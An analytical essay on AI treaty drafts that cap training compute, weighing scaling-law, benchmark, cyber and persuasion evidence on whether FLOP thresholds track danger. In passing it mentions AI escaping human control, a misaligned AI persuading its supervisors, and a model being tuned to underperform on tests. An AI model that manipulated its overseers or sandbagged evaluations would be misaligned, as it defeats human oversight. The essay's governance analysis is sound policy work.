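# Do Training-Compute Limits in an AI Treaty Track the Actual Risk?

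## What would an AI treaty restrict, and why training compute?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, develop or use advanced artificial intelligence. None is in force, but researchers and campaigners have published several drafts since 2023, some of them complete texts that include a withdrawal clause. The drafts are meant to reduce two risks. One is misuse, since a capable model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. The other is that humans could lose control of AI, especially artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Some drafters expect that this loss of control would end in human extinction.

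Both dangers depend on what an AI system can do and on who runs it for what purpose. Inspectors cannot measure these directly, but they can count the chips in a data centre and work out how many calculations the chips have performed. Most of the drafts therefore place their main limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model, in the hope that this will also limit the danger.

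### How training compute adds up

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

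That total covers two stages of training. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text or other data. Post-training is any later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples or reinforcement learning, in which an automatic signal rewards good answers. The computation used to run the model once people start using it is called inference. Answering one request takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use more compute for inference over time than it did for training.

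Scaling laws link compute to model quality. Researchers found these regularities by training many models of different sizes and plotting their prediction error, called the loss. As compute, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) grow together, the loss falls along a smooth curve, so a company can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one. The curve describes only prediction error, and it is harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

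A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that campaigns against building superintelligence, sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, performs 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach the limit, the same figure that MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives. A thousand would take twelve days, or a little over three weeks at half speed. The full-speed run uses about 280,000 chip-hours, which would cost half a million dollars at a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour. At half speed it would cost a million, which matches MIRI's own figure. Staff, failed experiments and data cost extra.

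### Why compute and not something closer to the danger

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written with US and EU regulation in mind. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make a shorter version of the same case in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Heim also worked on.

The case for restricting training compute rests on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to have lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because criminals can put them to worse uses and more people will depend on them. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and Erben and colleagues add that pre-training has become less closely tied to capability as developers find other ways to improve models.

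Compute's main advantage over better proxies for risk is that a developer can calculate it before starting a training run. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12 operations, or about 10^24. Companies already do this calculation because they have to book the chips. Nobody can calculate a model's capabilities in advance the same way. MIRI's staff write that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the dangerous model exists.

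Outsiders can also check compute use. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data, which matters much more between rival states than between a regulator and a firm. A few companies also dominate the hardware supply. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Smaller runs are harder to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, estimates that intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre a tenth of that size could easily handle a run of 10^24 FLOP. To find data centres too small for satellites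 and power meters to reveal, a treaty would depend on sales records, mandatory declarations and informers.

A compute limit is also harder to game than a limit on test scores. A developer could tune a model to do badly on a test, but one who cuts compute gets a worse model if the training methods stay the same. That condition matters, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given capability. Compute limits can also spare smaller developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million, so a limit in that range leaves universities and small firms alone and gives a treaty fewer actors to monitor. This benefit mostly disappears at 10^24 FLOP, where a run would cost about $700,000 at the same rate.

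### Triggers and caps

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They argue that what a developer must do about the risk should depend on tests of the model itself, and that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more reversible the requirement it triggers should be. Erben and colleagues would use the limit to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models.

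A training-compute limit can be a trigger, above which developers take on extra duties such as testing or reporting but may still go ahead, or a cap, above which training is forbidden. The same number can serve as either, but mistakes are more serious with one than the other.

If a harmless model is above the compute threshold, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork under a trigger, whereas under a cap nobody gets the model at all. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, it escapes scrutiny under a trigger, which is bad, but any other laws and company policies still apply. Under a cap that serves as the main safeguard, the developer can build that dangerous model lawfully and openly, perhaps with inspectors on site.

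Drafters have seen this problem, and both draft treaties with compute caps also ban superintelligence outright, however much compute is used to train it. Such a ban does little to stop anyone from building it, because someone would first have to recognise that a model is superintelligent. Nobody can do that in advance, which is why the treaties limit compute.

### The thresholds already in law

Governments have so far used training compute only as a trigger for regulatory requirements. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's governor vetoed one bill with a 10^26 threshold, Senate Bill 1047, and signed a milder one,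 Senate Bill 53, in 2025. New York followed with its RAISE Act.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 | Published safety documents, reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
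| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notice to the government, results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26 | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed in 2024 |

These laws do not all count the same operations. The EU's total is cumulative, and a recital of the Act includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, that it took 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, and that re-measuring every small variant of a model would be impractical. That was a reasonable reading of 2024 practice, but a treaty that counted only pre-training would leave post-training unlimited.

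### The treaty drafts

The compute thresholds in proposals for international agreements are mostly lower than those in law, and they vary widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found four in which regulation starts at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The proposals are mostly aimed at the same systems, so the spread is a fair indication of how little anyone knows about where danger begins.

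Andrea Miotti, then at the company Conjecture, wrote an early proposal for a cap with Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Under it, states would ban systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold. Developers of systems at or above a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and risk assessments. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the text describes as imperfect proxies. According to the draft's summary, the thresholds are expected to come down over time.

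Miotti's draft bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above its compute limit, including models that already exist. States would have to forbid people to run OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers do much of their training in 16-bit or shorter formats. Read literally, this definition might count hardly any of the compute in such training. An annex could fix the definition in a sentence, but even compute, the easiest of the proposed quantities to count, needs a careful counting rule.

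Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", in which crossing a compute threshold triggers oversight. They leave the threshold, and the method of counting compute, to the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. Public evaluators would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Unlike some other drafts, this one makes no exception for an international laboratory to train above the threshold. The treaty's effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to make evaluations valid, reliable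 and comprehensive.

MIRI's draft of November 2025 is the most detailed of the three, and it combines a cap with a trigger. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). For runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. On-site inspectors from both countries would check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and they would have to approve it in writing. The coalition's technical body could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The counting rule is stricter than Miotti's because it counts a run at its 16-bit equivalent or its raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

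The third number, the Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP, applies to models that people already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, whose training took more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the parameters of many of them, and no treaty can recall those files. MIRI's draft lets everyone keep using these models but limits their improvement. It treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training and bans such runs above the threshold. So under a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, people could still legally use models from runs ten or a hundred times larger, and could train each one further with up to 10^23 FLOP in a single run.

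| Draft | Oversight begins | Ban begins | Existing models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Banned, including possession and use |
| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Left to safety institutes | No fixed line; a pause if audits find unacceptable risk | Not specified |
| MIRI (2025) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Use allowed; further training limited |

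A cap on total training compute also needs a limit on computing speed, because an unmonitored cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough. MIRI's draft therefore requires states to move every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites within 120 days. The figure is based on how long 16 H100s would take to reach the draft's compute limits: a week for the Monitored Threshold, two and a half months for the post-training limit and two years for the Strict Threshold. The drafters hope that anyone who kept to the chip rule but tried to break the cap would take long enough for others to notice. MIRI's staff concede that clusters this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

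The draft also restricts research. States would control or prohibit work on methods that would greatly raise the capability of general-purpose systems or greatly cut the compute they need, along with work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this provision, which is unusual in an arms-control text, but include it because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the compute limit. Although their compute cap is the most elaborate so far, they do not believe it would work by itself.

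Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They believed that models of this size were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but wanted a margin for algorithmic improvements made before a treaty took effect. MIRI's staff imagined the treaty starting one to two years after publication. The treaty's technical body could change the thresholds, subject to a veto by either the United States or China, and in an emergency its director could change them alone for thirty days.

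So far nobody has changed the thresholds. MIRI's summary of May 2026 repeats all three training thresholds and the 16-chip rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal again that July, under the same title, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. The abstract still states that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" and warns that advances in capabilities or methods could hurt it. The 2025 version made the same claim with the same numbers, so either the original limits left a generous margin or the claim is now bolder.

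### Talks and proposals in late 2026

Governments are a long way from agreeing to such limits. After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says the two sides would have to agree on a threshold for how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and suggests an AI agent breaking into websites as a likely case. In November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of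 military SI*, the understanding appeared in no written statement, and Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute or any other measurable quantity.

Companies and researchers have been more willing to name a metric, and lately it has tended not to be training compute. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The company suggested setting the first threshold partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is another form of the loss used in scaling laws, so the proposal would limit a model's prediction error rather than the compute used to train it. That would account for better algorithms, which a FLOP count misses. It would also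 lose some of the timing advantage of a compute limit, because a developer can forecast perplexity but can confirm it only once the model exists. As MIRI's staff had already remarked about loss in general, perplexity means little until someone links it to what the model can do.

Other proposals also restrict hardware but don't limit the compute used to train each model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable, at 15% in their main estimate. They see the cap as a way to gain about a year for governments to adopt something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement. A group of more than two dozen academics would stop production of chips that can train new models and allow only chips for running approved ones. Two of them explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

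### Adoption, compliance and effectiveness

A treaty's worth depends on more than the metric it uses. One simple way to keep the parts separate is to write the expected benefit as a product:

expected risk reduction = adoption × compliance × effectiveness

Adoption is the chance that the relevant states join. Compliance is how far those states, and the companies and laboratories inside them, follow the rules after joining. Effectiveness is the share of the risk that the treaty would remove if every relevant state joined and complied. Because these factors multiply, a treaty that is close to zero on any one of them would remove almost none of the risk. Judging by the autumn's diplomacy, adoption is currently the smallest of the three for any compute cap.

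How well training compute tracks danger is a matter of effectiveness. If a state could obey every line of the treaty and still end up with the kind of system it exists to prevent, better inspections would not help, because the inspectors would find nothing wrong. But the choice of metric affects compliance and adoption as well as effectiveness. Drafters picked FLOP largely for the sake of compliance, since rivals who distrust each other can check it. A limit on capabilities might match the danger better and still do worse overall, if nobody could verify it or no government would sign something so vague. A low cap can raise effectiveness but lower adoption, because signatories give up more.

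In MIRI's draft, the 16-chip rule and the inspections serve compliance, while the research restrictions and the low thresholds serve effectiveness. MIRI's staff describe these thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts, and that illicit research afterwards will not make 10^22 enough either.

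## How well does training compute predict dangerous capabilities?

MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit works only if training compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with test scores, and test scores with dangerous abilities. The link between compute and prediction error is among the most reliable findings in machine learning. The evidence linking test scores to real danger comes from the few areas where somebody has run the tests, mainly hacking and persuasion.

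### From compute to prediction error

The best-known scaling law for language models comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their results. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so any given amount of compute has a best split between a bigger model and more data. If a developer always uses that split, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above E by the same percentage.

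Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. Such a model uses more FLOP than it needs to reach its error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by replacing each model's FLOP with the lowest count that would have reached the same error. An inspector counting raw FLOP would sometimes overrate a model, which is the safer mistake for a treaty. Critics worry more about underrating. The formula's constants apply to one design and one kind of data, and a developer with cleaner data or a better design gets a lower error from the same compute.

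### From prediction error to test scores

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their prediction error, so most studies compare compute directly with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, makes this comparison for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, which contains hard mathematics problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

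MIRI's cap happens to lie where GPQA scores in Denain's data start to climb, but that point moves as newer models such as Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outscore older ones trained with the same compute. The data also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

Any single benchmark has quirks, so researchers have also looked for a general ability behind performance on many of them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) measured this ability with one number, which accounts for about 80% of the differences between models across the paper's benchmarks. Within families of models that share a training method and differ mainly in size, this number rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and compute explained more than 90% of its variation.

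*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, and is 50% when C equals D. Although the fit used no compute data, the estimated capabilities were roughly linear in the logarithm of compute.

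They also estimated the slope, using three generations of Meta's Llama models with four sizes in each. Their equation is C = k × ln(FLOP) + b, where C is capability, k is the return to compute, and b represents the quality of the training method. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability score. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The slope ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations, so the second decimal place is uncertain.

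OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, provides a check from a different company. People in the industry believe that its pre-training took about ten times the compute of GPT-4. The Llama slope predicts a gain of 0.39, and the actual gain was 0.49. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, makes a similar comparison using eight Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 performed on the trend or slightly above it. The link between compute and test scores thus held through another tenfold increase at the top of the range.

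The best evidence that compute only partly predicts a model's abilities comes from forecasting. Pimpale and colleagues studied the frontier models among 38 language models with public scores, meaning those that were the best for their compute or their release date. Compute explained more than 91% of the variation in two general measures of ability, but so did release date. They then fitted curves to older models and used them to predict the benchmark scores of newer ones. For frontier models, the best forecast from release date had a typical error of 8 percentage points, against 10.5 for the best forecast from compute.

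The date may predict the scores of leading models better than compute does because it reflects everything that improves over time, including both methods and compute. Developers found better methods in the same years that they scaled up their training runs, so a plain correlation between compute and scores includes some of the gains from better methods. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, large and small, compute did better than the date, with errors of about 10 and 15 points respectively. Compute is therefore more useful for predicting the difference between large and small models than for predicting how good the next leading model will be.

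### When a smaller training run beats a larger one

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a clearly better model than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely had the smaller training run. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI could improve its model more by putting compute into post-training than into pre-training. Until late 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times more on pre-training than on post-training. New methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates very roughly that a developer using them could cut pre-training compute tenfold and keep the same performance. In its example, a $200 million pre-training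 run with $2 million of ordinary post-training does no better than a $20 million run with $2 million of the new kind. OpenAI was also short of time, and experimenting on a smaller model was quicker.

The table compares capability scores from Ho and colleagues with estimates of training compute. The estimates for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are those used in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), and the one for GPT-4.5 is based on industry talk. The upper bound for o3 comes from Epoch AI's remark that o3's compute was less than three times GPT-4's. The figure for Grok 4 is also from Epoch AI, and was the largest training run it knew of in July 2026.

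| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 4 × 10^25 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.09 |
| o3 | under about 6 × 10^25 | 2.51 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | unpublished, probably below GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

xAI's Grok 4 ties with o3, although training it took at least eight times as much compute. On the Llama slope, tripling GPT-4's compute would add about 0.18, a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and o3, so most of that gap must have come from something else. On the same slope, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5 by scale alone. The lowest of the three Llama slopes gives about 106 times, and the highest gives about 16.

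Defenders of compute limits can fairly reply that the final run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The progress still depended on compute, but that compute was spread across thousands of smaller runs that a limit on each single run would not restrict. Epoch also expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, as the gains from scaling up low-compute post-training ran out.

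Two models with published parameters show the same pattern at a much smaller scale. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including the pre-training of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. In Denain's comparison, it beat older models trained with the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI reported that it nearly matched the company's own o4-mini on reasoning benchmarks. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o4-mini scores 2.47, which is 0.18 below GPT-5, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. OpenAI chose the benchmarks for its comparison with o4-mini, so gpt-oss-120b may have been further behind in general use.

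These two models are much stronger evidence against the legal thresholds than against MIRI's. Both fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but MIRI's cap of 10^24 would have forbidden them. However, they exceeded that cap by only a factor of four or five, and developers at that scale were already close to the best models in the world.

Larger models may also have helped to make the smaller ones. A developer can use a large model to write training examples for a small one, and Epoch asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated the effect of compute, because the extra help would have distorted the relationship. That was right for their purpose, but their slope therefore describes models trained without such help, and a treaty has to deal with both kinds.

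Researchers cannot extend the comparison to the present. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues already had to base their forecasts on release dates, because most leading developers had stopped disclosing compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra at the top of its capabilities index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162), but neither the developers nor Epoch appear to have published a training-compute figure for any closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity large developers have for research, training and inference, but not how much went into any one model. So the published evidence that compute predicts capability mostly stops in 2025, just as post-training was becoming dominant. A treaty with mandatory declarations would give its inspectors the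 data that outside researchers lack.

### From test scores to dangerous abilities

The ability to work alone on long tasks is more relevant to the loss of control that MIRI's drafters fear than the ability to answer science questions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, more than most individual benchmarks do. Their two fitted lines together imply that ten times the training compute makes the tasks a model can do about four times as long. The lower and upper Llama slopes give factors of about 3 and 5.5. This is the closest available estimate of how training compute affects dangerous capabilities, and it assumes that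 the training method stays the same.

Training compute predicts a model's average performance better than its particular abilities. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Owen could predict a model's overall result on a large collection of tasks from its compute, but not its result on an individual task. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Other researchers have argued that these jumps come from how tests are graded, because steady improvement in each step looks like a leap when a long answer counts only if every step is right. That argument is less reassuring for a treaty than for forecasters. A cyberattack also succeeds only if every step works, so the all-or-nothing grade may be the one that matters.

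Scores also depend on the software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, using a deliberately simple program to relay the model's commands. It scored about 33%. The best public setup reached 62% with the same model, and therefore the same training compute.

A single score for general ability can miss a model's weakness or strength in the area that matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* found a typical correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, so a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Part of that correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost everything. Coding, a skill close to hacking, is one of the exceptions. GPT-4.5 outscores Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet on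 a combined scale of general ability, but Josh You of Epoch told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI judged its larger model to be the worse coder.

Cyberattack is the danger with the best direct measurements. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyberattack abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a security flaw, and simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. The main simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

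The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from just under seven months earlier on the long attack. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that its simulated networks have no active defenders, that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and that the finding covers only hacking. The closed models in the comparison also came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a later British and American test in which a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months.

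AISI did not compare the models' training compute, so its results do not establish whether more compute makes models better at hacking. They do show how quickly hacking ability spreads. If open-weight developers trail by about half a year, then on the day a compute cap takes effect, people can already download models roughly as capable as those the leading companies had half a year before. The results also show that short-task scores only loosely predict success in long attacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro equalled Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but got less far into the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, so a regulator with only the short-task scores would have overrated V4-Pro.

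There is less public evidence on biological and chemical weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that general models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. GPQA scores also rise with compute, so it is reasonable to think that this kind of knowledge increases with scale. But being able to answer questions about an experiment falls short of being able to carry it out, and these tests don't show how much a higher score narrows that gap.

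### Persuasion and biological design

Scale seems to matter less for persuasion than for most dangerous capabilities. A persuasive AI could help a government manipulate voters or, if misaligned, win over the people who supervise it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this ability comes from model size. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

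Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across all models, ten times the compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. The gain was 1.8 points among open models that they gave identical post-training, so that the models differed mainly in scale. But among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both thought to be much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, of the same estimated size, moved people by 8.6 points. The difference between the two versions exceeds what Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

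Changes that took little compute also made small models more persuasive. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Special post-training raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B's pre-training took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4o and below the 10^24 cap in MIRI's draft.

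That result is a little less alarming than it looks because the small model relied on a larger one. The small model generated at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o picked the most persuasive. Under a treaty, though, people could still use GPT-4o-sized models they already had to pick the replies.

The 2026 follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), gives a reason why model size might matter so little here. It compared leading models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. After the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. The AI's lead fell to zero when the researchers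 limited it to a debater's message length and speed, with about 51 words per message and a delay of about a minute and a half.

The advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly, and small models can write quickly too. The experiment didn't include small models, so it cannot show that they would beat the debaters. But together with the 2025 results, it suggests that a compute limit would do little to restrain AI persuasion, at least in text.

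Specialised biological models are a different kind of exception. They learn patterns in DNA or protein sequences as language models do in text, and some can propose new sequences. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences from 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. Its drafters evidently thought that danger could begin at a far smaller scale when the training data is biological. The studies that link compute to capability cover language models, so they don't show what a biological model of a given size can do. A single threshold for all models will be too high for biological models or too low for language models. MIRI's draft would at least make a biological run of 10^23 FLOP subject to approval, since it is above the Monitored Threshold.

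### Hooker's critique and the coarse filter

Before most of the evidence above existed, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued from similar mismatches that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker holds that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that regulators overestimate anyone's ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. She also noted that no model in use at the time met the 10^26 FLOP criterion of the US executive order. The order therefore addressed future dangers its drafters believed in, and not the harms of models already in use.

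Much of Hooker's argument has held up well. GPT-5, released a year after the paper, did not fit the ranking of models by compute. xAI's Grok-3 became the first known model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and it did worse in the persuasion tests than the much smaller GPT-4o. None of the curves linking compute to capability changes sharply at 10^26 or at any other threshold now in law. Hooker's complaint about future dangers is weaker, because a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before the dangerous model exists, and the first model crossed the executive order's threshold within seven months of the paper.

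Heim and Koessler argue that a filter can be rough and still be useful. A regulator deciding which models to test needs the most dangerous ones to be above the compute threshold, but doesn't need compute to rank the top five correctly. The evidence suggests that compute meets this need fairly well. It separated big models from small ones better than release date did. Even the surprisingly efficient models of 2025 used a lot of compute by historical standards, and a filter at 10^24 FLOP would have caught them. However, the testing workload would grow. Epoch projects that the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from about ten by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, so a regulator would have to keep raising the threshold or hiring testers.

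This reply defends a trigger much better than a cap, because a cap only works if every model below the line is safe. Judging by the Llama slopes, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of between 16 and about 100. If a method discovered after the treaty gave the same gain, a legal run of 10^24 would produce a model that previously required between 10^25 and 10^26.

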